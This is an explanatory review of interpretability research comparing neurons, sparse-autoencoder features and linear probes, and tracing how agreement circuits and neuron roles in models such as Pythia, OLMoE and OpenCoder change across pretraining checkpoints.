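Dictionaries trained with different random seeds also learn partly different features, according to a finding by Paulo and Belrose cited in *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The absence of a feature from one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. This makes it especially hard to study how training builds knowledge, because a feature in one checkpoint's dictionary may have no clear counterpart in the next checkpoint's, even if the model has hardly changed. He and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting one dictionary to all checkpoints at once. Hidden units don't need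 to be matched in this way because each keeps its place in the network throughout training, although what it responds to can change.

### Learned features and plain probes

If sparse autoencoders recover the units in which a model represents concepts, a probe should work better on the autoencoders' features than on raw activations. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues in which the features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

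The data-processing inequality makes this result less surprising. An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features can't hold more information about a property than the activations do, and the reconstruction error suggests that they often hold less. The features could still make the information easier to extract, for example from fewer labelled examples, but the evaluation found no reliable gain of that kind. A plain probe is the sensible default for a researcher who already has a property in mind and labels for it. Autoencoders are useful because they need no labels and may reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for.

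Saurez and colleagues also try to explain why linear methods work. Attention heads copy information out of the residual stream through linear maps, and the final word-scoring step is linear too. They prove that whatever such a map reads must lie in a subspace, often a single direction, that stays the same in every context. They tested this by training a small transformer on division modulo 97 with an MLP in place of its linear output step. The network reached about 95% accuracy, yet a linear probe on its vectors reached only about 20% in runs where the vectors lacked a regular circular arrangement. The probe succeeded in runs where that arrangement developed.

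Saurez and colleagues define a feature as something a linear map can read, so their theorem covers only features of that kind. It also gives no reason to expect the directions to coincide with neurons. Any such reason has to come from the nonlinear part of the network.

### Why hidden units are a privileged basis

The nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each hidden unit separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes. For example, if two units have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. A purely linear step would have given the same answer either way. Researchers call axes that the architecture singles out in this way privileged, because this can encourage features to align with them during training.

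Most comparisons between neurons and autoencoders had used the output of the MLP block, after the second matrix has mixed the hidden units. In Llama 3.1 8B, each hidden unit adds a multiple of its own 4,096-number vector to that output, so even if a task depended on only one hidden unit, that unit's contribution would be spread over thousands of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suspected that this choice had made neurons look worse than they are.

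### Measuring a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence patterns that ranged from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". They paired each sentence with one whose subject had the opposite number. They used 300 pairs per pattern to choose the units and 40 new pairs to test them. The measure m was the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one, before conversion to probabilities.

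A good circuit should be enough by itself, and the model should fail without it. Two ratios express this. In each, a unit that the researchers ablate takes its average activation:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with every unit ablated) / (m of the full model − m with every unit ablated)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with every unit ablated) / (m of the full model − m with every unit ablated)

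Suppose m is 4.2 in the full model and 0.2 with every unit ablated. If keeping only the circuit gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.6 / 4.0, or 0.9. If ablating only the circuit gives 0.6, its completeness is 0.4 / 4.0, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Completeness helps detect redundancy. For example, if two groups of neurons each carry the subject's number, either one may be enough to choose the verb, but ablating one leaves the other working.

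### About 200 neurons for agreement

Arora and colleagues first ranked units by integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, and added them to the circuit starting with the highest-ranked. At comparable faithfulness and completeness, circuits of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

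The remaining gap came from the ranking method. Integrated gradients, run here with ten steps, can give noisy estimates in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs a single backward pass. It computes gradients in a simplified copy of the model that freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of the nonlinear function at their values for the current sentence. A unit's score is its gradient times the difference between its activations on the two sentences of a pair.

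RelP also halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which keeps the scores from growing. Llama's hidden units multiply two such quantities, so a frozen unit computes something like 3x². At x = 2, its value and slope are both 12, so slope times input gives 24, twice the right amount.

With RelP, about 200 hidden units gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching the autoencoder features. RelP used a simplified copy of the model to choose the units, but the tests ran on the original model. Circuits also needed far fewer hidden units than MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models, and when the researchers chose units from single sentences instead of sentence pairs.

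The figure of 200 counts a hidden unit once for every position in the sentence where it matters, so the number of distinct units may be lower. It also leaves out attention, which kept working during the ablations and has to carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb. Connections are far more numerous than neurons. When Arora and colleagues pruned the links among the top 1,000 units, they had to keep about 100,000 links to get above 80% faithfulness. However, the hidden units did about as well as the autoencoder features even though the comparison favored the autoencoders, because a circuit of features could include the whole reconstruction error at a position as a single unit.

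### A small circuit and neurons with one meaning

This result refutes, for a simple rule of grammar, the assumption in earlier studies that neurons were too tangled to give small circuits, but it does not show that each of the 200 neurons has one meaning. In the example of the three features, if a researcher tested the layer only on texts that were either French or had none of the features, the first neuron would track French perfectly, and its responses to dates and football would never show. The agreement sentences vary little except in grammatical number, so they can hide the neurons' other roles in the same way.

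The neurons' responses to ordinary text suggest that they have other roles, or at least respond to an odd range of tokens. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neuron at the last noun responds positively to the English pronoun "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another neuron, active at the subject, responds negatively to plural subjects in English and positively to Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". Its automatic description mentions only the Portuguese token "podem". A reader who knows that the task is agreement can see grammatical number in these responses, but it would be hard to guess from the responses alone.

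Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

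This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step toward naming the city. But the group labels are imprecise. One "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un", and one "Dallas" neuron responds mostly to Houston. The six groups also leave out more than 90% of the circuit. The most influential "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the city to the state in most of 50 such questions. Since the same neuron works for many states, it can't be where the model stores each state's capital. It seems to help select the kind of answer.

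### Whether superposition was the right explanation

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for most polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had helped to establish the idea of superposition with a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The new reading is that this neuron detects V shapes. It also fires for pool tables but not for a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

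Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron's meaning extends to neighbouring ones. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If most neurons develop this way, a neuron's mixture of meanings reflects how it learned, whereas superposition would make the mixture nearly arbitrary.

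In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job.

The earlier figure, from the 2023 project on GPT-2 XL, was 1.7% of neurons, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two numbers are not comparable. A fairer comparison is within GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, the Hindustan Times reports. Because the model is the same, the whole difference comes from better tools and a different standard. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural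 Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

People can often find a common idea in a list of examples if they look hard enough, as the annotators did with random directions in BERT. A description of a neuron, such as "V shapes", becomes convincing when it correctly predicts how the neuron responds to new inputs, including ones it should not respond to.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a different kind of evidence that Goodfire has since published. In a mixture-of-experts model, where only some of the MLP blocks process each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. This means that few neurons matter much for any one token, which fits the small circuits for agreement. But superposition also requires features to be rarely active, so this result alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

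Even if most neurons had good descriptions, it would be hard to know what those descriptions leave out. Nanda told the Hindustan Times that a neuron with an innocent meaning could do something quite different in combination with another. Anthropic's interpretability team had spent years trying to explain models fully by splitting them into interpretable components. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch from their text alone. Another is the growing need to investigate why models misbehave. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*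 (2025) as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

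## Following probes, neurons and features through pretraining

Cammarata's idea that a neuron's meaning spreads from one use to neighbouring ones is a claim about training, so testing it requires measuring the same model at a series of checkpoints. Researchers first did this with probes, and later with hidden units, attention heads and learned features. Some conclude that a model's internal organisation settles early and others that it keeps changing, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count as a change.

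### Probes at successive checkpoints

In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT whose layers all share one set of weights, for a million steps on 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia articles and books. Along the way they fitted linear probes to its vectors. In layer 8, the probes for parts of speech and phrase types improved steeply over the first 100,000 steps and then levelled off. The probe for semantic roles (who did what to whom) peaked at about 150,000 steps and then declined slightly.

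Chiang and colleagues suggest that the layer lost some of this information while ALBERT got better at its training task. But the information may only have become harder for a linear probe to extract, or easier to find in another layer. When probed for parts of speech, the layers near the output at first did worse than those near the input, then overtook them, and then declined.

They also tested ALBERT without a probe, by having it reproduce every word of an intact sentence. It learned determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns. It learned to predict hidden words in a similar order, but more slowly. Word frequency may explain much of this order, since English has few determiners and uses them often, while most names are rare.

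ALBERT's recall of facts, such as a person's religion, fluctuated throughout training, and the final model was not always the best. Chiang and colleagues infer that the model's knowledge depends on the text it has seen recently, but they did not check which texts came before each rise or fall.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, repeated the pretraining of RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, and saved about 62 checkpoints over a million steps. They used linear probes to test for linguistic properties and the model's own word predictions for the other tests.

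| What the tests covered | How the model answered | Share of training needed for 97% of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic properties of words | Linear probe on its vectors | 20% |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | Gave one sentence a higher probability | 36% |
| Facts and common sense | Filled a blank or gave one sentence a higher probability | More than half, for most tests |
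| Reasoning | Chose among two to five words | Many abilities never learned |

The order is plausible, but the measure exaggerates the gaps. Suppose a probe scores 90% on the untrained model and 97% at its best. It reaches the threshold at 94.1%, after only 59% of its improvement. A test of facts whose score rises from 0% to 25% reaches the threshold only after 97% of its improvement. The tests also differ in difficulty, since naming the right word out of a whole vocabulary is harder than preferring one of two sentences. Elhelo and colleagues likewise found that when OLMo-3 learned a fact depended on the question format.

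In tests of reasoning, RoBERTa did no better than guessing at comparing the sizes of objects, and its ability to choose between words such as "always" and "never" mostly declined from the start of pretraining. RoBERTa has about 125 million weights, so these results are weak evidence about the far larger models that came later.

ALBERT's recall of facts fluctuated while RoBERTa's improved slowly, a difference Liu and colleagues attribute to the choice of tests. Chiang and colleagues had used part of one collection of facts. RoBERTa also levelled off quickly on those facts but kept improving on other collections. Grammar still generally came before facts when Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on Wikipedia, only on news or only on stories.

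In the same study, probes with a hidden layer scored much higher than linear probes even on a RoBERTa with random weights, in some cases close to their best score at any checkpoint. Such a probe has little room to improve as the model trains, so its curve is a poor measure of what the model learns.

### Information the model cannot yet express

A probe learns its own weights from labelled examples, whereas a language model scores words with weights that it is still learning. It scores "is" and "are" by taking the dot product of its final vector h with the stored vector for each word. If d is the stored vector for "are" minus the one for "is", then "are" scores higher when h · d is positive. If h is (1, 2) and d is (1, −1), h · d is −1, so "is" scores higher. If training then changes d to (0, 1), h · d becomes 2 and "are" scores higher, although h has not changed.

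He and colleagues separated the two effects in Pythia-6.9B. In simple agreement sentences, a linear probe on the final vectors could identify the subject's number almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Probes that saw only the words of the prompt stayed near chance, so the wording alone did not reveal the subject's number. The researchers then replaced the stored word vectors with those from other intermediate checkpoints, but none did better than chance on the final vectors from step 512. Immature word vectors therefore can't fully explain the gap, and the final vectors probably still had to change.

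Later in training, replacing the word vectors seemed to help. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B chose the right verb in 80.0% of cases with its own word vectors and in 92.5% with the finished model's. But this gain is harder to interpret, because accuracy fell to 56.6% when the researchers rotated the finished model's vectors to match the earlier ones as closely as possible.

The best evidence that the word vectors affect the timing comes from small models of 31 million weights that He and colleagues trained. They varied only the learning rate of the stored word vectors, which sets the size of each adjustment. In this experiment, the probe and the model each had to identify how common the next token was. The gap between them closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. Each setting had a single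 run, and the stored word vectors made up about 42% of the weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a larger gap, in a model with 32 billion weights. The researchers injected a vector into the model's activations and tested whether the model could report the vector's location. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe found the location with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of pretraining, the model's answers were 89.6% accurate. The same kind of probe scored 37.2% before any training, compared with 11.3% on shuffled labels, so part of its success came from the network's structure.

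Probe curves also differ by model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed for bindings, the pairings that a prompt sets up. Probe accuracy rose during training in Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights. In the models with 160 and 410 million weights, accuracy showed no reliable trend and ended no higher than the baseline of one in six.

### Neurons that recur in other training runs

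A probe curve shows when a property appears in training but doesn't identify any neurons. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed individual neurons in five independently trained copies of GPT-2 Small. They call a neuron universal if some neuron in another copy responds to the same text in nearly the same way. Over five million tokens, they computed the correlation between a neuron's activations and those of every neuron in the other copy, and kept the highest value. They subtracted the highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other copy's layer. Rotation preserves the layer's information but mixes its neurons together, so the difference measures how much the match depends on individual neurons. A neuron with a best match of 0.85 and a rotated match of 0.25 scores 0.60, above their threshold of 0.5.

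Universal neurons made up 4.74% of all neurons at step 100,000, 5.56% at step 200,000 and 5.71% at step 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and more than 90% were in the last two layers. Layers 3 to 5 changed most.

These figures don't show when universal neurons first appear, because the earliest checkpoint is already a quarter of the way through training. Persistence here means only that a neuron keeps having a counterpart in another copy. The two neurons could change together and respond to something else, and a neuron without a counterpart could have a stable role.

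Setting the universal neurons to zero changed GPT-2's output probabilities substantially, especially for neurons in the first layer, while zeroing the others had little effect. This is surprising, since about 94% of the neurons are not universal. Zeroing equal numbers of each kind, matched for how strongly they activate, would be more informative.

### The agreement circuit in Pythia

Yao and colleagues tracked neurons for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random starting points. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred the singular verb. The median accuracy of the ten copies was 96.9% by step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training. The finished Pythia-1B made errors only on sentences with a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb.

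At each checkpoint, the researchers ranked the neurons at the subject with RelP, the gradient method that Arora and colleagues had used. They then found the smallest group for which ablation removed at least half of the model's preference for the right verb and patching produced at least half of the change expected from swapping the subject's number. In most copies, this group shrank until about halfway through training and then levelled off, while accuracy stayed roughly constant. Its membership was fairly stable, and in the median copy, 85% of the neurons in the smallest group belonged to the group at every checkpoint after step 8,000.

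Two copies of Pythia-410M were exceptions. Their groups grew sharply again at about steps 83,000 and 123,000, where the training loss had also spiked. A probe that still detected the subject's number would not have revealed this change in the mechanism.

The attention heads that carried information to the verb changed more than the neurons did. None of the ten copies had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. In Pythia-1B, where the leading head was first in layer 15 and later in layer 13, the researchers tested which head each neuron worked through. They changed the neuron's activation and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated this while holding one head's input from that neuron fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Many of the same neurons gradually switched from the layer 15 head to the layer 13 head.

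The circuit of 18 hidden units and one head describes the finished Pythia-1B:

- Ten units at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond strongly to plural nouns. They respond about as weakly to singular nouns as to words that aren't nouns.
- The head in layer 13 carries the signal to the position before the verb. A single direction in its output has about the same effect as the whole output.
- Eight units in layers 14 and 15 act on the choice of verb. Some favour the right form and others oppose it.

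The circuit also worked on ordinary Wikipedia sentences, where ablating it removed 73% of the preference and patching it produced 82% of the expected change. It failed on sentences with an extra adverb.

Yao and colleagues built this circuit partly by hand, starting from 21 candidate neurons and pruning three whose removal made little difference. They did this only for the final checkpoint, so the ten subject neurons can't be compared directly with the larger groups from earlier checkpoints. The evidence that circuits thin out comes from those groups, which they measured the same way at every checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, however, the group had nearly returned to its earlier size by step 50,000.

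### Attention heads and MLP blocks

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied larger units, the 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks of OLMo-7B. They used 40 checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 200,000, plus the finished model, and prompts about ten relations such as capitals and film directors. Accuracy first reached 80% at step 25,000 for facts about places and at step 70,000 for facts about people.

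For every token, they traced the computation back from the output and kept only the connections that contributed more than a threshold. They then sorted the attention heads by which tokens they contributed to. General heads contributed to more than 10% of all tokens on average, while others contributed mainly to the names in a fact, to the answers for one relation, or to the answer for a single fact. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, general heads from 94 to 233, and heads specific to single facts from 11 to 99.

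The heads for single facts changed most. Their overlap between the last intermediate checkpoint and the finished model was only 0.2, where 1 means identical sets. But that checkpoint is step 200,000 of about 650,000, so the comparison spans more than two thirds of training. Most answers also have only a few tokens, so one appearance is usually enough to put a head in this group, and small fluctuations could produce much of the turnover.

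The MLP blocks looked steadier, and most kept a general role. Hakimi and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. They required a block to take part in 90% of the relevant tokens instead of 10%, and a block's thousands of neurons have different functions and together contribute to nearly everything.

A smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, also seems to have become more specialised. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how consistently the same components recur in the circuits for different examples of a task. This reuse was 44% to 67% in the first 32 billion tokens, then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion. For much of training, however, the model performed near chance on three of the tasks, so their circuits show which components affected its guesses, not how it solved the tasks.

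### Stability and change in the same model

Two studies of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, reach nearly opposite conclusions. Each of OLMoE's 16 layers has 64 small MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, which has ordinary MLP blocks. They measured a neuron's importance as the increase in the log-probability of the right answer when the neuron's output is added. A neuron that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.22 has an importance of ln(0.22/0.20), or about 0.095. They tested 906 examples of facts, word patterns and social associations.

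Wang and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons at each checkpoint with the top 1% at the next, dividing the number of neurons in both lists by the number in either. In OLMoE this overlap dipped to 17.1% at step 200,000 and reached 44.2% by the end, which means that about 61 of every 100 top neurons stayed on the list. In OLMo-7B the overlap peaked at 10.2% and fell to 4.9%, or about nine in 100. They conclude that OLMoE forms a stable core early and that OLMo-7B never does.

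Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found continual reorganisation in OLMoE. They used a different measure of importance:

importance = √( Σ (p × a)² ) × |w|

Here a is the neuron's activation on a token, p is the weight the model gives the neuron's expert, and w is the vector the neuron adds to the output. The sum runs over all tokens in a sample of text, such as mathematics or code. A neuron with activations of 3 and 4, an expert weight of 1 and a vector of length 2 has an importance of 10.

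Zhou and colleagues ranked all neurons in a layer by this score. The median rank correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.939 for OLMoE and 0.842 for another model, OpenMoE. Between the first and last checkpoints it was only 0.337 for OLMoE and 0.450 for OpenMoE. If the change at each step were independent of the last, a correlation of 0.94 per step would fall to about 0.54 after ten steps. So OLMoE's ranking can change little from one checkpoint to the next and still end up very different.

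| Model | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Top 1% of neurons for factual and other relations, neighbouring checkpoints | Overlap of 44.2% late in training |
| OLMoE | Ranking of all neurons, neighbouring checkpoints | Median correlation of 0.939 |
| OLMoE | Ranking of all neurons, first and last checkpoint | Correlation of 0.337 |
| OLMo-7B | Top 1% of neurons for factual and other relations, neighbouring checkpoints | Overlap of 10.2% at most |
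| OLMo-7B | Roles of whole MLP blocks | Most stay general |
| Pythia-410M | Neurons for agreement at the subject, after step 8,000 | 85% of the smallest group always present |

The two rows for OLMo-7B are also consistent. An MLP block can contribute to nearly every token throughout training while the neurons that matter most inside it change. The same happens with experts. In OLMoE the median correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.990 for whole experts, higher than for neurons. Zhou and colleagues also identified intervals in which the model's choice of experts hardly changed but the neuron ranking shifted noticeably. Most of these intervals showed the same pattern on new text, so changes in the choice of experts don't explain the shifts in ranking.

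Comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints also depend on how far apart they are, as in the TX-Ray study. The difference between OLMoE and OLMo-7B is also harder to interpret because the models were trained on different mixtures of text, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

Some broader patterns can settle while the individual neurons behind them keep changing. In OLMoE and OpenMoE, Zhou and colleagues found that neurons important for one kind of text, such as code, overlapped much more between two samples of that kind than between different kinds. This was already true after 20 billion tokens and remained so. The behaviour of the code model in *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) also settles while the neurons responsible for it keep changing. Fine-tuning changed OLMoE's neuron rankings much less than pretraining had. The largest shift came in the first stage of fine-tuning,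 when the model learns from example answers, with a median correlation of 0.972.

### Features shared by several checkpoints

Learned features, unlike neurons, are hard to match from one checkpoint to the next. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, solved this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for several checkpoints at once. The crosscoder receives the vectors x₁, x₂ and x₃ that three checkpoints produce for the same token, and computes

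f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + E₃x₃ + b)

x̂ₖ = Dₖ f + bₖ

The list f holds one activity per feature, which all three checkpoints share. Each checkpoint k has its own matrices Eₖ and Dₖ, so a feature can have a different direction in each. Training minimises

loss = Σ |xₖ − x̂ₖ|² + Σ fᵢ |Dₖ,ᵢ|

The first sum, over checkpoints, is the reconstruction error. The second, over checkpoints and features, penalises each feature's activity in proportion to the length of its direction Dₖ,ᵢ. If a feature isn't useful at one checkpoint, the crosscoder can shrink its direction there to zero, which removes that term of the penalty.

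A feature may exist at a checkpoint without affecting a particular behaviour. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated how much ablating each feature would reduce the model's preference for the right verb at each checkpoint, and divided the size of each effect by the total over the checkpoints. If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, its relative effects are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The researchers estimated the effects with integrated gradients, the method used to find knowledge neurons, because ablating every feature separately would take a lot of compute.

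They chose checkpoints of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The second corresponds to roughly step 2,000, the point by which Yao and colleagues found that the model had learned agreement. In the crosscoder study, too, accuracy rose above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed roughly level. The features that mattered for agreement kept changing:

| Relative effect after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens | What activates the feature |
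|---|---|
| 0.53, 0.33, 0.15 | The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" |
| 0.55, 0.10, 0.34 | The singular noun "woman" |
| 0.02, 0.68, 0.30 | Plural nouns for people, such as "students" |
| 0.00, 0.18, 0.82 | Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" |
| 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | Prepositions |

Early features tend to detect single tokens, and later ones tend to detect grammatical classes. A probe for grammatical number would have missed this shift, because it can get the right answer from either kind of feature. OLMo-1B showed a similar trend over a longer period of training, up to 3 trillion tokens.

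BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, developed features that several languages share. After 6 billion tokens, one feature detected main verbs only in English. Later checkpoints had a feature for the idea of a boss, which responded to words such as "chief" and the Spanish "jefe". By the end of training, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of the features that mattered most for number agreement, although the overlap had dipped in between. The features Hindi shared with the other languages were mainly for punctuation and brackets. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, which may require separate features.

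The labels are less certain than the effects. Bayazit and colleagues wrote them by looking at the text that activated each feature most, and annotators who studied BERT found equally clear themes for random directions. The crosscoders covered only the middle layer of each model and three or four checkpoints in all. They usually reconstructed activations well, but did worse when the checkpoints were far apart in training.

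The findings for Pythia-1B seem to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that mostly the same neurons at the subject remained important. But Yao and colleagues compared neurons from step 8,000 onwards, while the crosscoder's second checkpoint is from about step 2,000, so much of the change in features could have happened between those steps. The same neurons may also have remained important while the inputs that activate them became more varied.

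A crosscoder is poorly suited to testing that possibility. Each feature has a single activation shared by all the checkpoints, so the same inputs activate it at every checkpoint. If a neuron's meaning broadened from "vans" to plural nouns in general, the crosscoder would tend to show one feature fading and another appearing. To test Cammarata's claim directly, a researcher would have to describe the same neuron at many checkpoints and check each description against new text.

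## One code model read with a probe and with its neurons

In two papers published in November 2026, Wilam follows the same hidden units of one code model through 35 pretraining checkpoints and trains probes at three of them. *Calibrated concept profiles* describes the method. *Representational drift in a code model* uses that method to test whether the same neurons keep responding to a piece of Python grammar after the model has learned it.

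The model is OpenCoder-1.5B, which Huang, Cheng and colleagues (*OpenCoder*, 2025) trained on 2 trillion tokens of code and related web text in 607 programming languages. They also released intermediate checkpoints. They raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps and then held it constant until a short final phase. The constant rate makes it easier to study how the model changes, because a falling rate makes the weights change more slowly regardless of what the model has learned. One step covers about 4.19 million tokens, so the earliest checkpoint, at step 1,000, comes 0.2% of the way through training.

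Wilam calls each element of Python's grammar and each built-in name, such as "len", a construct. Of the 188 constructs with prompts, 169 passed a check that the model's tokenizer usually starts the construct with the same token.

### A profile of the "for" loop

A neuron that is active on "for" may be responding to the loop, to the word or to the code around it. To separate these, Wilam generates three sets of prompts:

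- Set A has 720 prompts that each contain a "for" loop. The loops have eight different shapes, and variable names, indentation and neighbouring statements occur at rates measured in 253,398 public Python files.
- Set B has 720 prompts in which the token "for" does some other job, for example in a comment, in a string or in a list comprehension such as [2 * x for x in prices].
- Set C is ordinary code, generated at the same rates without regard to any construct.

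The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on sets A and B, and record the activations of all 147,456 hidden units at the token "for".
2. Use set C to measure each neuron's usual mean and standard deviation. Do this separately for 20 kinds of position, because a neuron's usual level differs between, say, a keyword near the start of a prompt and a name near its end.
3. Subtract the usual mean from each activation in A and B, and divide by the usual standard deviation.
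4. For each neuron, average the results over A and over B, and subtract the B average from the A average. The resulting list of 147,456 numbers is the calibrated concept profile.
5. Take the 5% of neurons with the largest numbers. These 7,373 neurons are the carrier set.

Suppose a neuron has a usual mean of 0.2 and a usual standard deviation of 0.5, and averages 1.4 on loops and 0.4 on other uses of "for". Its standardised averages are 2.4 and 0.4, so its entry in the profile is 2. Another neuron with the same usual mean and standard deviation averages 3.0 on loops and 2.8 on other uses. It responds more strongly to "for", but its entry is only 0.4 because its two averages are close.

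OpenCoder processes text from left to right, so at the token "for" it has no access to the rest of the loop. The profile can reflect only the text before the token, such as a new line in A and an opening quotation mark in B, and whatever the model has inferred from it.

To measure noise, Wilam generates sets A and B a second time, with the same eight loop shapes but new names and surroundings, and compares the two resulting carrier sets. The carrier sets share a median of 84% of their neurons in a trained model and 28% in an untrained one, while two random sets would share 5%. A 16% change in the carriers between two checkpoints could therefore come from the prompts alone.

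For whole profiles, the distance between the two draws is

d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two profiles. If the two draws have a cosine of 0.98, d is 0.2. Two checkpoints with a cosine of 0.5 are at a distance of 1, or five noise units. In OpenCoder, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed by a median of 8.6 noise units at the start and 3.6 after 84 billion tokens, so the method can detect change even at that spacing.

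An earlier study shows why a noise unit is useful. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) used a fixed threshold to sort the output coordinates of the MLP blocks in an eight-layer Python model into active and inactive. For grammar constructs, the average share of neurons that responded to the construct but not to its keyword ranged from 1.6% to 9.9%, depending on the thresholds. The highest share in the paper, 62.5%, is 10 of 16 neurons. The study also did not remove neurons to test whether they mattered.

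The new method passed its basic checks. The real profile was a median of 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the profiles Wilam got by shuffling the labels A and B. But which neurons count as carriers depends on choices in the set-up. Using coarser kinds of position in step 2 gave carrier sets that shared only 73% to 87% of their members with the original sets. Changing the mix of surrounding code moved the profile by a median of 2.3 noise units. For eight statements, including the "for" loop, sets A and B also differed in the other statements they contained. These problems affect comparisons between checkpoints less, because every checkpoint gets the same prompts.

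### Between the token and the loop

OpenCoder's vocabulary has separate tokens, with unrelated embeddings, for an indented "for" and a "for" at the start of an unindented line. At the end of pretraining, the carrier sets of these two tokens shared 49% of their members. The carriers for "for" as a loop and "for" in a comprehension overlapped by only about 25%. Neither the token nor its use as a loop is therefore enough on its own to determine which neurons are carriers.

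During training, the neurons came to depend more on the loop itself and less on which token began it. The overlap between the neuron sets for the indented and unindented "for" rose from 0.44 at the first checkpoint to 0.59 at the last, as a share of the maximum possible given the noise in both sets. It also rose for the other eleven constructs whose keyword has two such tokens. Crosscoder features in Pythia had shifted similarly, from single tokens to grammatical classes.

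### The probe reaches its ceiling

Wilam also trained linear probes on one layer's residual stream at the same token to separate set A from set B. The test prompts had shapes that did not appear in the training prompts, so a probe could not succeed by remembering a shape. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 0.50. The table gives medians over 164 constructs.

| | Untrained | 4.19 billion tokens | 84 billion tokens | 2.03 trillion tokens |
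|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.653 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Margin | 3.2 | 13.8 | 16.5 | 14.8 |

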